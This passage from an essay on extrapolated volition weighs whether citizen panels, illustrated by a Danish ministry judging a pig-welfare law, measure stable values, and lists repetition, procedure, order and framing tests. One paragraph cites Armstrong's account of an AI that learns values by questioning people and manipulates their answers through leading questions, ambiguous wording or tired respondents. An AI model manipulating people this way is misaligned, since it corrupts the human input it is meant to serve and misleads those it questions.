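The other middle position treats the current procedure as a starting point. Yudkowsky calls his proposal an *initial dynamic*, meant partly to determine from people's extrapolated volitions what should replace it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, with each version approving the next. The ministry could ask every panel how to improve the procedure as well as whether to pass the law.

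This allows for mistakes without requiring an independent moral truth. Suppose a panel approves of the law but says it should have heard from farmers. If a later panel hears from them and rejects the law, the ministry has good reason to regard the earlier verdict as a mistake. It can still pay forecasters according to the procedure in force when they made their forecasts.

But a series of small improvements can end far from where it began. If ten revisions each raise approval by three points, the total shift is 30 points, and every panel may have agreed to the next step. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He also considers a "Last Judge", who sees the predicted outcome and can only accept or reject it. He worries about giving the past a veto over the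 future, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by changes that later generations were glad of.

### Tests a good measurement should pass

If panels do measure something stable, their results should have certain properties, which the ministry can test:

| Test | What the ministry does | What could pass despite being biased |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the same two weeks with new members | The same persuasive speakers each time |
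| Different procedures | Compares talks, farm visits and written debates | Several formats that share one misleading briefing |
| Order | Shows half the members the stalls first and the other half the wounds first | A programme in which neither half hears from farmers |
| Framing | Asks some about room for pigs and others about the price of pork | Members who made up their minds before they arrived |

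*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI system that learns its values by asking people questions and can manipulate the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words, or ask leading questions. For the framing test, the ministry can vary each of these deliberately and see how much the verdict changes. It should also ask people to compare laws in pairs. Arbital notes that experimenters can get people to prefer one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, by making each pair draw attention to a different quality.

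Two of the measures Yudkowsky proposed for extrapolated volition correspond roughly to these tests. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's volition is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a person would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. The tests don't cover a third measure, *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. A panel could therefore pass every test in the table and still reach a conclusion that Jens wouldn't understand today.

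Repeating the procedure requires large panels. If 60% of Danes would approve and members decide independently, two panels of 100 can differ by 14 points by chance alone. Two panels of 31, the size of the Danish assembly, can differ by 24 points. Members also influence one another, which makes the chance differences larger.

Real deliberations provide only indirect evidence on these tests. The Danish assembly, the New Zealand jury on assisted dying and the Korean nuclear panel each ran once, so we can't tell from their verdicts how reliable the procedures were. In Korea, support for resuming construction barely changed between the end of the reading and the end of the three-day session, but both totals came from the same people and could hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. Some participants in the Danish poll on the euro changed their minds repeatedly, so the result may have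 depended on the date of the final vote. The interviews about pregnant sows suggest that people's views depend on which facts they learn, but don't show whether people who eventually learned all the facts would agree if they had learned them in different orders.

Failing these tests would mean different things on the two views. If presenting the same talks in two different orders gives results of 45% and 65%, someone who holds the measurement view should doubt at least one of the results. On the definition view, each result may be correct for its own procedure, but "what Danes endorse on reflection" doesn't yet refer to a single figure.

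Passing the tests wouldn't prove the procedure valid, because it could be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. Carlsmith imagines machines so blissful that people who spend time in them regularly come to see bliss as the highest good. A panel whose members spent a session in one might reach the same verdict every time, whatever order they learned things in and however the ministry worded the question. That panel would probably pass the tests more easily than an ordinary one, but we still wouldn't know whether the machine had shown its members something they had been missing or had addicted them.

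The ministry can check validity on matters of fact. It can test whether members finish the two weeks knowing how much space a sow has and how often sows injure one another, and reject a procedure that leaves them more confused. This would protect people like Carlsmith's Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. But Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes seem mistaken, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only straightforward case of a mistake about facts. Panel members could answer every factual question correctly and still disagree about how much more they should pay for pork to give a pig more room.
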